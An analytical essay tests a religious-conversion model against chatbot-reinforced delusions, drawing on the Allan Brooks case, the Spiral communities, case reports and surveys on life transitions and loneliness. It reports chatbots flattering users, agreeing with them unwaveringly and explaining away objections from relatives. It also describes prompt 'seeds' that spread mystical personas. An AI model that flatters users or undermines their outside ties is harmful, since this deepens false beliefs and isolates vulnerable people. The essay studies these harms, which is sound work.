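A chatbot user forms the affective bond with the chatbot itself. A convert's new friends held their opinions before they met the convert, but in a long conversation the opinions a chatbot expresses come largely from the user. A user who comes to share them may be accepting their own ideas, restated more confidently.

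Relationships outside the chatbot can still hold a user back, but friends and family have less chance to object. The student's wife in Lofland and Stark's study could attend the prayer meetings and be visibly embarrassed. A chatbot user's wife sees only that he is on his phone, and she can't object to what he is reading unless he tells her about it. If she does object, the chatbot may explain her objection away, much as church members attributed doubts to attacks by Satan. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) describes a user who challenged a chatbot's claims of sentience with articles and accounts from personal contacts. The chatbot dismissed this evidence and persuaded the user that they were in danger because they had discovered a suppressed secret.

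Intensive interaction is the easiest condition to meet and also to mismeasure. A programmer who spends ten hours a day fixing code with a chatbot has the contact but no doctrine for interpreting events. Members of the support group that Michigan Public visited describe long, rambling conversations in which the chatbot kept affirming them, which is closer to the original condition. One member, James, had thought he was communicating with a digital god.

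The distinction between verbal and total converts also applies to chatbot users. Some say that their chatbot is conscious but go to work as usual, while others resign, spend their savings or write to the authorities. If the model holds, the two groups should differ in how much daily contact they have with the chatbot.

### Where the comparison strains

Unlike Miss Lee, who wanted converts, nobody at OpenAI wanted users to believe in past lives, though the company does want them to come back. In DT Next's *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here's how it happens*, a reprint of a New York Times investigation, OpenAI's safety research lead explains that the company optimises for users returning regularly rather than staying for hours on end. Pursuing that goal may encourage flattery, but it doesn't favour any particular doctrine.

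A friend could draw a person into a religious group or hold them back, so counting a convert's friends mixed the two effects. Most people don't get an AI-reinforced belief from a friend, so friends can act mainly as a check on it, unless they find the belief exciting themselves. If isolation matters at all, its effect should therefore be clearer among chatbot users than it was among converts.

Constant contact with a chatbot also requires much less commitment. Anyone who moved into the Unification Church's communal house must already have been fairly committed, but a chatbot user can have ten hours of contact on the first day, before believing anything. Because chat logs are timestamped, this should make it easier to find out whether contact produces belief or the other way around.

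Recruits who found the church's fixed doctrine absurd went home. A chatbot adapts to the user and can develop ideas about physics with one person and past lives with another, so the user can start with much less prior agreement.

It is also unclear which kind of religious group a chatbot resembles. Outside ties mattered mostly in groups that the public looked down on. The public accepts using ChatGPT but would look down on the belief that it has chosen someone to save the world. Relatives may see nothing to object to for weeks and then learn of the use and the belief together. In that case, outside ties would have little effect early on but could matter a great deal once relatives knew about the belief.

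Leaving should also be easier for chatbot users. In a comment published by CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, a researcher who has studied minority religions for nearly two decades writes that members find it hard to leave once they have married within a group, raised children in it and broken with old friends, although most groups still have a high turnover. A chatbot user has no spouse or children who share the belief, and is more likely to keep it because of the money or reputation they have staked on it. People may therefore give up AI-reinforced beliefs faster than religious ones.

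### The Spiral communities

Some users formed something like a movement. For *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, Lopez (2025) searched by hand through hundreds, perhaps thousands, of Reddit accounts. She found chatbots that had taken on similar mystical characters, which she called Spiral Personas, and that wrote at length about spirals, recursion and their own awakening. She found almost no cases from before January 2025 and a sharp rise at the start of April, mostly with GPT-4o, the ChatGPT model then in wide use.

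Lopez's typical user reported in April that a chatbot had "awakened". In May, the user introduced it on Reddit as one half of a "dyad", often a romantic one, and gradually stopped posting about earlier interests. By June, the pair were working on a project together. Some users posted "seeds", short prompts meant to bring out the same sort of character in other people's chatbots. Lopez tried a few on the later ChatGPT 5, and they worked about half the time. Other users founded forums, wrote manifestos or campaigned for AI rights. The Week's *Spiralism is the new cult AI users are falling into* quotes Lucas Hansen of the nonprofit CivAI, who says that users and chatbots develop these texts together and that the users then post them to draw other people in.

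These users had fellow believers and tried to recruit more, which makes them much more like Lofland and Stark's subjects. Rolling Stone's *This Spiral-Obsessed AI 'Cult' Spreads Mystical Delusions Through Chatbots* contrasts them with the more familiar cases of people who withdrew from everyone. Moderators of ordinary forums quickly removed their posts, and Lopez reports that this often prompted them to set up their own forums. Weak outside ties seemed to matter most for religious converts in this same setting, where outsiders reject a group and it then gathers separately.

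Still, Pollak and colleagues see some coordination inside these groups but little emergent order. The cult researcher Matthew Remski, in a report excerpted by CultNEWS101 (2025), calls the movement "a shared spiritual hobby with a very powerful and ambivalent agitator".

Lopez's list of the strongest predictors includes neither life transitions nor isolation. She names psychedelics and heavy cannabis use, mental illness, neurodivergence or brain injury, and an interest in mysticism or pseudoscience. This is only weak evidence against the conversion model, because a Reddit history seldom shows a divorce or a lack of friends, and she had no comparison group of other Reddit users. The interest in mysticism looks like seeking, though people on mystical forums would be expected to have that interest anyway.

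Lopez compares the characters to parasites that use people to spread. A commenter on her post thought this left out the users' reasons. The commenter argued that if users believe the text comes from sentient beings in need, then posting it is misguided altruism, and any explanation has to start from that belief. Lopez agreed that altruism played a part, but thought the users were also acting on an inflated sense of their own importance, which the chatbots had encouraged. Members of the Unification Church had both motives, since they were trying to save the world and thought they had been chosen to do it.

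### The case for calling it a cult, and the case against

Pollak argues that even a user who never meets another believer is in a cult of sorts. He describes the user and the chatbot as a bubble of two, in which their tie to each other is stronger than any tie to other people. Followers used to wait months in an ashram to see their guru, but Pollak expects gurus to release chatbot versions of themselves that followers can talk to all day.

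He and his colleagues also propose a mechanism, in which a chatbot does what a religious group does, but faster and with fewer safeguards. Members of charismatic churches learn to hear God's voice as separate from their own thoughts, but this takes months of practice, and at first they have to imagine both sides of the conversation. A chatbot supplies the other side from the first evening, and there is no pastor or fellow member to notice that a new user is in trouble.

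The philosopher Lucy Osler gives the best reasons for doubting that chatbot users undergo a conversion, in an interview for Nautilus' *Why You’re More Likely to Develop AI-Psychosis than to Join a Cult* (2026). She accepts that people also share delusions with partners and within cults, but argues that even people who reinforce a false belief have their own perspective and their own contact with the world. A chatbot has neither, and the user is always at the centre of the conversation. If she is right, there is no existing worldview for the user to convert to, so "conversion" is a poor word for what happens. According to Gizmodo, Lopez also rejected the cult label, because the AI systems were not acting together and the people had organised themselves.

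Osler's objection holds against the parts of the model about recruitment and doctrine, which had already done poorly in the studies of religious groups. It is much weaker against the parts about outside ties and intensive interaction. A user who builds a belief from their own ideas still needs someone to question it, perhaps more than a person who adopts one from others, because there are no fellow believers to disagree about the details.

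### Three weeks in the life of Allan Brooks

Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter in Ontario, gave the New York Times his entire ChatGPT history, which makes his case better documented than any of Lofland and Stark's. On 6 May 2025, after watching a video about pi with his eight-year-old son, he asked ChatGPT to explain the number. Over the next three weeks he came to believe he had discovered a new kind of mathematics that could break the encryption protecting banks and governments. He warned the National Security Agency and the Canadian police.

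DT Next carries the newspaper's analysis of the transcript. *Man vs. Machine* (Milton, 2026) adds details of Brooks's life, and the *Amended Complaint* in his lawsuit against OpenAI (Tech Justice Law Project, 2025) reproduces dated replies. The table separates what Brooks or the chatbot wrote at the time from what he or others said later.

| Condition | Recorded at the time | Remembered or claimed afterwards | Unknown |
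|---|---|---|---|
| Tension | Told the chatbot that he had always felt destined for something greater | Mostly happy, but felt capable of more; the lawsuit describes a normal, self-sufficient life | How strong the feeling was before the flattery began |
| Religious way of solving problems | Took his doubts about the theory to the chatbot itself | Believed in God but was not religious; had used ChatGPT for advice during his divorce | Whether he relied on it more than on people |
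| Seeking | Opened with a simple question about pi | Liked science, philosophy and chess | Whether he was looking for anything larger |
| Turning point | Nothing reported | Separated in 2022; dissolved his business during the divorce | Whether anything changed in early 2025 |
| Affective bond | Named the chatbot Lawrence on the fifth day | Had come to trust it over about two years | Whether attachment or belief came first |
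| Few or neutralised outside ties | Friends' enthusiastic texts; his brother's objection, which he passed on to the chatbot | Withdrew from his family as the belief grew | Whether an objection from his friends would have stopped him |
| Intensive interaction | About 300 hours in 21 days | Skipped meals and slept badly | How much of the time went on interpreting everyday events |

Of the model's conditions, the turning point fits Brooks's case least well. His marriage had ended about three years earlier, and no account mentions a new job loss, move or bereavement that spring. A researcher could extend the window to three years to include the separation, but a large share of adults would then meet the condition.

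He also had plenty of friends, and the four old friends he sent screenshots to were curious and enthusiastic. Louis, his best friend of 20 years, texted back "You might be onto something!" and came to share the belief. His older brother is the only person on record as telling him to snap out of it. When Brooks reported this to the chatbot on 19 May, it replied that his brother had not been there "for the whole process" and offered to write him a simpler version of the story. Brooks was already playing the matter down in front of his brother. The *Amended Complaint* reproduces this exchange with its date and time, which puts the neutralising of an outside tie on record.

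ChatGPT gave Brooks the kind of contact and flattery that a house full of believers would provide. He wrote 90,000 words, and ChatGPT replied with more than a million. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, ran the company's own safety tools on one conversation of more than 200 messages. Milton reports that the chatbot agreed unwaveringly in 86% of those messages and flattered Brooks as unique in 91%.

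Another chatbot, Google's Gemini, ended Brooks's belief. He had consulted it once before, and it had replied that if his theory was viable he would be a modern Einstein. On 24 May he opened a new chat and took care not to lead it, and it put the chance of his being right close to zero. After about half an hour of passing each chatbot's messages to the other, he no longer believed. Lofland and Stark would have expected only a close relationship to have this effect. Joe Alary, another man in Milton's article, gave up a similar belief after programmers he had hired found that his work was meaningless. A competent stranger may be enough to end a belief that makes technical claims, because such claims, unlike those about a past life, can be tested.

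Brooks does not clearly meet all seven of the model's conditions, so on a strict reading his case is evidence against it. But he may not be a good example of a convert. He acted like a total convert, yet asked the chatbot for a reality check more than 50 times. A psychiatrist who read parts of the transcript saw signs of a manic episode with psychotic features, and noted that Brooks was using cannabis. His therapist did not think he was psychotic or clinically delusional.

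He is also not a typical user. The newspaper wanted to know how chatbots lead "ordinarily rational people" into false beliefs, so it had good reason to choose someone with no obvious risk factors. The lawsuit's account of an untroubled earlier life should also be read with some caution. Former members of religious groups retell their past after leaving, and the CREST comment notes that they may draw on stories of victimhood or undue influence. A plaintiff has a further reason to do this, because such a story could help the case.

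### Five predictions

A fair test would record people's circumstances before any problems start and then follow those people over time. Unless stated otherwise, the outcome in these predictions is AI-reinforced belief.

1. Users will develop such beliefs more often in the six months after a life transition than comparable users who have had no transition. The prediction fails if the two groups do equally badly. It also fails if the beliefs start after changes to the chatbot, such as the updates of spring 2025, and equally often in people whose lives were stable.

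2. Among people in transition, those who keep a confidant will do better than those who lose one, with less emotional dependence as well as fewer false beliefs. If both groups fare alike, the prediction is wrong. The loss has to come before the heavy use. Tom Millar, a former correctional officer in Milton's article, lost his wife only after months of believing that he was a visionary physicist, and her departure came before he realised that it was nonsense. If most losses follow that order, weak ties are a result of the harm and the model has cause and effect reversed.

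3. A friend will protect a user only if the friend knows what the chatbot has been saying and doubts it. Brooks's friends knew and were delighted. If users with several close friends are equally safe whether those friends are sceptical, enthusiastic or unaware, then company itself protects people and the objection that Lofland and Stark emphasised does not.

4. Hours spent using the belief to explain everyday events will predict who acts on it, for example by resigning or contacting the authorities, and hours spent on other tasks will not. Equal risk from ten hours of coding and ten hours of talk about a cosmic mission would refute this. So would a trial in which some believers, chosen at random, cut back such talk and went on acting on the belief just as often as the rest.

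5. An earlier interest in mysticism or a search for meaning will be common among people who join Spiral communities, but no more common among lone believers than among other users. If lone believers turn out to have been seekers too, a chatbot's ability to fit its doctrine to the user matters less than it seems, and prior agreement belongs back among the predictors.

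## Evidence on life transitions

A life transition predicts harm only if it comes before the heavy chatbot use and is more common among users who are harmed than among comparable users who are not. There is little direct evidence on either point. Doctors have described patients who had lost a relative or gone back to work, people with AI partners often mention a breakup, and two trials gave chatbots to people in the middle of a transition. None of these studies compares how often harmed and unharmed users had gone through a transition with a known date.

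### What a test has to measure

The order of events matters because chatbot use can itself cause a life transition. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), an analysis of 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude, describes users who adopted a false belief that the chatbot had endorsed and then ended relationships or moved away because of it. If a researcher later asked these users about recent separations and moves, these effects of the harm would look like its causes. Researchers therefore need to date both the transition and the start of heavy use. Chat logs can show when heavy use began, for instance the first week in which someone averaged more than two hours a day.

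Even when a life transition has a clear date, it may have the same cause as the harm. For example, someone in the early stages of a manic episode may quarrel with a partner and lose a job before anyone notices the illness. Factory closures and deaths in the family are better evidence because the user's state of mind is very unlikely to have caused them.

In *Can AI Cause Psychosis?* (Hastings, 2025), a psychologist calls the ages from 12 to 25 the "transition-age youth period". This stage of life may be risky, but it is not a transition in the sense used here. It lasts more than a decade, so it cannot explain why someone came to harm in a particular month.

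The comparison with other users matters because transitions are common. In recent years, roughly 8% of Americans moved each year according to one of the US Census Bureau's two main surveys, and roughly 12% according to the other. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counts layoffs and dismissals equal to about 1% of all jobs each month. The National Center for Health Statistics recorded about 2.4 divorces per 1,000 people in 2022 and about 3.1 million deaths in 2023. *Tracking the reach of COVID-19 kin loss* (Verdery et al., 2020) estimated that each death from the disease left about nine close relatives bereaved. The bereavement figure below assumes that other deaths leave about as many bereaved relatives.

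| Event | Rough frequency in a year, United States | Caution |
|---|---|---|
| Moving home | 8–12% of people | Much higher among people in their twenties |
| Losing a job | 12 layoffs or dismissals per 100 jobs | Some people lose several jobs, so fewer people are affected |
| Divorce | 0.5% of people | Leaves out unmarried couples, and many spouses separate long before they divorce |
| Death of a close relative | 8% of people | Some people lose more than one |

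Suppose that 10% of adults move in a year, 5% lose a job, 0.5% divorce and 8% lose a close relative, and that these events are independent. About 22% of adults would then have at least one such transition in a year, 12% in six months and 52% in three years. The true figures are probably somewhat lower, since divorce often leads to a move and the same people tend to move repeatedly. Still, if case reports include any transition from the past three years, perhaps half of all patients will have had one even if transitions have no effect.

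### Case reports

The 26-year-old woman who believed she was in contact with her dead brother had lost him three years earlier (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025), so his death supplied the content of the delusion but does not explain its timing. Just before she started using GPT-4o, she had a "36-hour sleep deficit" while on call as a medical professional. She then spent another sleepless night pressing the chatbot for traces of her brother and was in a psychiatric hospital several hours later.

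Her relapse gives a little more information about the cause. She had come off the antipsychotic and had just slept badly because of air travel, and the delusions returned largely without the chatbot's encouragement. The report mentions poor sleep before both episodes but no new loss before either. A work shift disrupted her sleep the first time and a flight the second, so the sleeplessness did not begin merely as a symptom or as a result of using the chatbot. But she was also taking stimulants both times and described herself as prone to magical thinking.

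*Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties who had gambling debts and stress at work, and whose parent had died a few years earlier. His symptoms began after he took a large amount of psilocybin with ketamine, cocaine and alcohol at a recreational event. He slept about five hours over six nights. Shah and Morrin consider the drugs the more likely cause and call any contribution from the chatbot speculative.

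During the episode, the man was confident about leaving his job for a career in music, and ChatGPT advised him not to leave without a plan. If he had resigned, an undated list of life events would have shown a lost job and a psychosis, but not which came first.

The patient who best fits the conversion model is a 30-year-old software developer described in *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk* (Treuer and Incze, 2026). She was under pressure about returning to a demanding job, had a two-year-old with recurrent infections, and had long been unhappy in her marriage. About a year before she saw doctors, she began discussing the marriage with a chatbot. Over several months, her use grew to several hours a day, often late at night, and she came to believe that her husband was secretly writing the replies.

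Treuer and Incze do not say whether she returned to work before or after she started using the chatbot, so even this case is not evidence that a transition came first. Her marital conflict worsened as her use increased, so a separation would also have been difficult to interpret. They also caution that people who are lonely or already becoming psychotic may seek out chatbots, in which case heavy use would be an early sign of the illness rather than a cause.

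All three reports describe lost sleep. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) adds the case of a 13-year-old girl who arrived at hospital with a low fever after a week of total insomnia. Her chat log had begun three months earlier. Sleeplessness is a symptom of mania as well as a possible cause, and four cases are too few to establish how often it precedes mania. Still, lost sleep is a more plausible explanation than bereavement for why these people fell ill when they did.

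Larger collections of cases provide little evidence about transitions because few of their compilers recorded them. *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk* (Abesadze, Fernandes and Rubin, 2026) reviewed 35 sources and repeatedly found earlier mental illness, drug use, disturbed sleep and prolonged chatbot use. Its table has a column for existing vulnerabilities but none for life events. *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots* (Chung, Bernier and Hudon, 2026) examined 71 news articles on 36 cases. Journalists often mentioned stress in the person's life, but mostly in broad terms, and only four articles noted any alternative explanation for the harm. The form used for Morrin and colleagues' 185 accounts had no question about earlier life events.

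One clinical study does have a comparison group. For *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) searched the records of 215,712 patients who had received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. They found 28 whose chatbot use had apparently worsened their psychosis, and 17 others with a psychotic disorder who had used chatbots for neutral purposes, such as finding recipes. The published comparison covers demographics, diagnoses and treatment, but not life events.

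Psychiatric notes often mention a recent death or divorce, so researchers could return to the same records and count such events. They would need to look at the period before the first symptoms, because a first psychotic episode can make someone lose a job or a relationship before anyone diagnoses it. Of the 28 patients, 61% were in their first episode, compared with 18% of the 17.

### Users with AI partners

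People who have romantic or close relationships with chatbots often trace them to a loss. *The AI Amplifier Effect* (2026), an interview study, includes three people who sought comfort in a chatbot after painful relationships and one who was unemployed because of ill health. After leaving a toxic relationship, one woman built a character resembling her former partner to help her recover from depression and suicidal thoughts. In *Digital Companionship* (2025), a 43-year-old divorced father turned to Replika, a companion app, after concluding that romance with a person was no longer realistic.

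Other people came to the same kind of relationship by accident. Many participants in *The AI Amplifier Effect* got the idea from social media influencers, and others saw promotions while using AI for something else, such as work. *Large Language Lovers* (2026) interviewed 13 people. Six described past trauma, including the loss of loved ones, as part of the reason the relationship worked. But three said it had grown out of tasks such as job applications and work advice, and four said it had started with creative writing or role-play.

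These interviews suggest that a breakup can lead someone to a chatbot, but they cannot show how often this happens, because the researchers interviewed only people who had formed a relationship with one. The accounts are also retrospective. Someone who has just separated is more likely than a happily married person to be looking for a partner of any kind, so recent breakups should be common among people with AI partners, as they presumably are among people on dating apps. A breakup would predict harm only if it were more common among people in damaging AI relationships than among others with AI partners. One participant in *Large Language Lovers* called their AI relationship "the most healing one that I had until now".

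*The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026) reports that some young adults gradually relied less on their AI partners once the circumstances that had led to the relationship were over, for example when they had finished exams or were seeing more of their friends. If dependence usually fades in this way, a transition may predict a few months of heavy use better than lasting harm. But one participant said that the relationship had been unhealthy and had kept them from their schoolwork.

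A move abroad can create the same need for company. International students in *Navigating Transitions* (2026) described facing uncertainty alone in a new country. When asked to imagine useful chatbots, several suggested ones that would put newcomers in touch with other students, clubs or group chats. The study was about design and did not test whether students who had recently moved became attached to a chatbot.

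### Transitions mentioned in conversations

*Who's in Charge?* has by far the largest sample, and one of its measures includes life transitions. The researchers used another AI model to rate conversations from one week in December 2025 for signs that the chatbot could distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions, which they call disempowerment potential. They also rated each user's vulnerability, a category covering mental health crises, social isolation and significant life transitions. About one conversation in 300 showed severe vulnerability. Disempowerment potential was more common at higher levels of vulnerability, as were signs that a user had actually adopted a distorted belief or acted against their own values.

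This is limited evidence that transitions are a predictor, because the category also includes crises and isolation, and the published figures do not separate the three. The researchers also saw only single conversations and had no dates for the events users mentioned. They treat the result as a correlation.

The topic of conversation alone could explain much of that correlation. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe disempowerment potential, compared with less than 1% of those on software development. A woman who asks Claude whether to leave her husband reveals a life transition, but she is also discussing a subject on which a chatbot can easily do harm. If she later asks it to fix a spreadsheet in a separate conversation, that conversation won't show that she is going through a transition. Comparing people with and without a recent separation who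 discuss the same topic would remove this problem, but researchers would need information from outside the conversation to identify who had separated.

### Trials with people in transition

*A random human peer is better than a highly supportive chatbot* (Li, 2025) reports a preregistered trial with 296 students in their first semester of university. Li randomly assigned them to one of three daily activities for two weeks: texting a fellow first-year student, texting a chatbot called Sam, or writing a one-sentence journal entry. The researchers designed Sam to be the ideal supportive friend that listened, validated feelings and checked in.

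Only the students who texted another person became less lonely. Their loneliness fell by about nine percent, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. The chatbot, Sam, reduced loneliness no more than the journal did. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) reports that Sam improved students' mood after a conversation and expressed more empathy than the human partners. The researchers suspect that students also needed to give support, which they did much less with Sam. The human pairs also had the advantage of having met briefly in the laboratory beforehand.

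The trial gives little sign that students in transition quickly become attached to a supportive chatbot. *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness* (Petrova, 2026) reports that very few students kept talking to Sam after the study, while a third of those with a human partner exchanged contact details. But the students sent and received only eight to ten messages a day, far fewer than in the reported cases of harm. The published accounts also include no measure of dependence or false beliefs. Even if none of the roughly 100 students who used Sam became dependent, the true rate could be as high as about 3%.

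The trial also cannot show whether starting university raises the risk, because everyone in it had just started. Including third-year students would have provided a comparison group. The researchers chose new students because the transition puts them at risk of loneliness, but most participants were not very lonely when the trial began. Starting university can evidently be a crisis for some students and a pleasant change for others.

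A chatbot can also help someone through a transition. *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026) reports a preregistered trial of *overit*, a single-session chatbot designed to change how people think about a breakup. The researchers randomly assigned 254 adults in the United States and Britain to a survey followed by the session, or to the survey alone. A week later, distress on a standard scale had fallen 5.36 points more in the chatbot group (95% confidence interval roughly 3 to 8). A smaller advantage remained after a month.

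Some of that benefit may have come from writing about the breakup, which the control group did not do. Li's trial controlled for this with a journal group, and in that trial the chatbot improved mood but not loneliness. A single session with a program built for one purpose is also very different from months with a general chatbot that is available all night. Still, a company that discouraged everyone with a recent breakup from using a chatbot would also turn away people a chatbot could help.

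### What comes with a transition

A life transition brings other changes, and one of these may cause the harmful attachment. Bereavement and separation cause grief, but they can also disrupt sleep, free up evenings and lead to a new prescription. They may take away the person who would have noticed that something was wrong. The comparisons below could help separate these effects.

| What changes | A comparison that would isolate it |
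|---|---|
| Sleep | People who lose sleep through night shifts or long flights, with no transition |
| Free time | People who lose a job and start another within two weeks, against those who stay out of work |
| Grief | People who lose a close relative who lived far away, so that their daily routine stays the same |
| Money | People who lose a job with a year's severance pay, against those who get nothing |
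| Medication | People who start or stop the same drug, with and without a recent transition |

How to analyse separation, sleep loss and chatbot use depends on the order in which they happen. If a separation causes sleep loss and sleep loss leads to harm, adjusting for sleep would hide a real effect of the separation. But if using a chatbot keeps someone awake and the exhaustion ruins their marriage, the separation is a consequence of chatbot use. Treuer and Incze's patient lost sleep because of late-night chatbot use, whereas Pierre and colleagues' patient had lost sleep before she first used a chatbot.

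If lost sleep causes most of the harm, a life transition such as a move could still predict harm, but only weakly, because many people sleep normally after moving and many who lose sleep have not moved. In that case, asking about sleep would identify more of the people at risk than asking about recent life events.

### A study that would settle the question

A case-control study is the practical choice for AI-reinforced beliefs and psychosis because they appear to be rare. Researchers would recruit people who had come to harm and match each with four unharmed people of the same age and sex who used the same chatbot in the same months. Interviewers would ask about a fixed list of events without knowing which group a person was in, and check the dates against leases, employment records and death certificates. They would count only events in the six months before heavy use began, or before the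 equivalent date for the comparison users.

If 20% of the affected users and 10% of the others had had a transition in that period, a study with about 115 affected users and 460 others would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Bergson and colleagues found only about a quarter as many affected patients at Vanderbilt, so several hospitals would have to take part.

The researchers could also compare each affected person with themselves at an earlier time. If transitions trigger the harm, they should be more common in the six months before heavy use than in the same six months a year earlier. Personality and family history are the same in both periods, so they cannot explain a difference, but people may remember the more recent period better.

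Emotional dependence on chatbots is probably common enough to study with a panel, which follows the same people over several years. Suppose that a fifth of users go through a life transition in a given year, and that 2% of them become dependent, compared with 1% of other users. Detecting that difference would take about 6,600 users, or about 67,000 for a harm one-tenth as common. Researchers who run large household panels already ask the same people every year about jobs, moves and marriages. They could reach 6,600 users by adding a few questions about chatbots.

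## Evidence on weak social ties: cause or consequence

Lonely people seem to turn to chatbots for company, and one large experiment suggests that using a chatbot also slightly reduces contact with other people. This evidence is better than that on life transitions because several studies questioned the same people more than once. But nearly all of them measured how many people someone sees or how lonely they feel. None measured whether anyone close to the person would notice a new belief and object to it, which is the narrower question the conversion model is about.

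### Few contacts, loneliness and nobody to object

*When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence* describes loneliness as a felt gap between the connection a person wants and the connection they have, so people with few contacts are not necessarily lonely. Someone can also feel close to their friends and still have nobody who would question what a chatbot has been telling them.

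| What the person lacks | A question that would reveal it | Someone who lacks only this |
|---|---|---|
| Contacts | How many friends and relatives did you see this month? | A night-shift worker who sees almost nobody but tells her sister everything on the phone |
| The closeness they want | How often do you feel cut off from other people? | A student whose many friends argue with all his ideas but, he feels, do not understand him |
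| Someone who would notice and object | Who knows what you discuss with the chatbot, and would they tell you if they thought it was wrong? | A contented husband with plenty of friends who has mentioned the chatbot to none of them |

The conversion model picks out the husband as the one at risk, although he would do well on any loneliness scale.

Weak social ties and harmful attachment could occur together for several reasons. People with weak ties may become attached more easily, or the attachment may take up the time and goodwill that friendships need. A third factor, such as depression, could lead someone to withdraw from friends and turn to a chatbot. All of these explanations could apply to the same person at different times.

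Isolation can serve as an early sign of harm only if it comes before the harm. The order matters less for the conversion model itself. In that model, a marriage that broke down because of the chatbot would still count as a neutralised outside tie, even though nobody could have used the breakdown to predict the harm.

### The 185 reports of harm

Morrin and colleagues analysed accounts submitted through a form on the Human Line Project's website between August 2025 and February 2026. The project received 237 responses, and 185 remained after the researchers removed duplicates and those with too little detail. Users wrote 95 of these. Parents, siblings or children wrote 40 of the other 90, partners wrote 27 and friends wrote 8, with the rest mostly from former partners, in-laws and others. Two clinicians read each account and marked the features it described, and a third settled their disagreements.

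Isolation was the most common outcome, appearing in 105 accounts (56.8%), but the two groups of writers differed enormously.

| Feature | Users' own accounts (95) | Accounts by other people (90) |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation | 29 (30.5%) | 76 (84.4%) |
| Relationship breakdown | 18 (18.9%) | 43 (47.8%) |
| Divorce | 0 | 11 (12.2%) |
| Used the chatbot for companionship | 30 (31.6%) | 7 (7.8%) |
| Married or in a relationship | 13 (13.7%) | 35 (38.9%) |
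| Single | 3 (3.2%) | 5 (5.6%) |
| No relationship status given | 79 (83.2%) | 50 (55.6%) |

The two groups of accounts describe different people, so the gap of 53.9 percentage points on isolation does not mean that users deny what their relatives can see. Part of the gap probably comes from the form. The version for relatives and friends asks outright whether the person isolated themselves or stopped engaging in real-world relationships, and it lists isolation again among possible harms. Someone worried enough to fill in the form is likely to say yes. The form also asks directly whether the person thought the AI was conscious, and the figure was again much higher in accounts by others (45.6% against 16.8%).

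Direct questions cannot be the whole explanation, because the form has no question about loss of insight (not recognising that anything is wrong), which still appeared in 60.0% of the accounts by others and 22.1% of the users' own. Relatives may write mainly about the most severe cases. They are also the people the user has withdrawn from, whereas a user who talks to a chatbot all night may not feel isolated.

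These figures don't measure how many friends people had before they used a chatbot. Morrin and colleagues note that companionship was the most common reason for using one, and that this is in line with the frequent isolation. This would be true if the isolation had come first, but relatives filling in the form report withdrawal as a change in the person. Someone who stopped seeing friends because of a chatbot and someone who had already seen nobody for years could both be recorded as isolated.

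Even with dates, the reports could not show that isolation raises the risk of harm, because unharmed people don't write to a support group.

The accounts gave a relationship status for 56 people, of whom 48 had a partner and 8 were single. These figures overstate the share with partners, because the form asks how the writer knows the person, so all 27 reports by partners reveal a relationship. Without those reports, the count is about 21 with partners and 8 single. People also mention having a husband or wife more readily than they mention not having one, and those with nobody close to them have nobody to send in a report about them. The reports therefore can't show that people with partners are at greater risk, but they do show that harm is not confined to people who live solitary lives.

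### Do lonely people turn to chatbots?

In November 2026, Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital published a survey of about 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports that 33% of respondents had used AI as a companion, and that those who used it as a friend were lonelier than the rest. Yet about 93% of respondents had at least one strong in-person friendship. Even if everyone in the remaining 7% had used an AI companion, nearly four in five companion users would still have had such a friendship.

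Most of these young people therefore felt they were missing something other than a friend. Their friends could in principle notice and object, but only if they heard about the chatbot. Young people with online-only friends were more likely to use AI for company. An online friend may hear a lot about someone's ideas without seeing that he has stopped sleeping. The Gallup researchers say they cannot tell whether loneliness leads young people to AI, whether AI affects their social lives, or whether other circumstances explain both.

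*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) cites a study of students who used companion chatbots built on GPT-3, an early language model, in which 90% were lonely, compared with 53% in similar student populations. Loneliness could have led the students to use the chatbots, or using the chatbots could have made them lonely.

Researchers have to survey the same people repeatedly to find out whether weak ties come before chatbot use or after it. Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, surveyed more than 2,000 adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia every four months for a year. *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that 26% to 30% of them were using chatbots at any one time for social purposes such as advice on life decisions,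 regular conversation or company. People who felt more emotionally isolated in one survey tended to report more of this use in the next, as did people who scored lower on a broader measure of social connection. This is the best available evidence that weak ties come first, although it concerns ordinary social use and not harm.

The same study tested the role of life transitions more directly than any case report. Its surveys asked about moving home, breaking up, starting a steady relationship and becoming a parent. Hedrih reports that people who had been through a major life event did not go on to use chatbots more. People who had been through a breakup tended to feel less connected four months later, but they did not use chatbots more either. This counts against the simplest version of the idea, that transitions lead people to use chatbots more. A transition could still make existing use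 more dangerous, and surveys four months apart could miss three weeks of very heavy use like Allan Brooks's.

Being single was no better as a predictor. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 American users of Character.AI, a site where people talk to fictional characters, romantic partners and other personas, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. Among people whose use was similar at the start, single people did not later use the site more intensively than people in relationships, use it more for company, or tell it more about themselves. The heaviest users were less likely to answer the second survey, so the result may not hold for them. Still, together with the 48 people with partners in the Human Line reports, the result suggests that a company would learn little from a user's relationship status.

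### Does chatbot use reduce contact with people?

Folk and Dunn also looked for an effect in the other direction. People who increased their social use of chatbots tended to feel more emotionally isolated four months later, but the study measured isolation with a single question. Greater use did not predict a decline on the broader, more stable measure of social connection. Folk and Dunn call their analyses exploratory and urge caution. Chatbot use may affect how isolated people feel without changing the rest of their social lives, or the finding on isolation may be due to chance.

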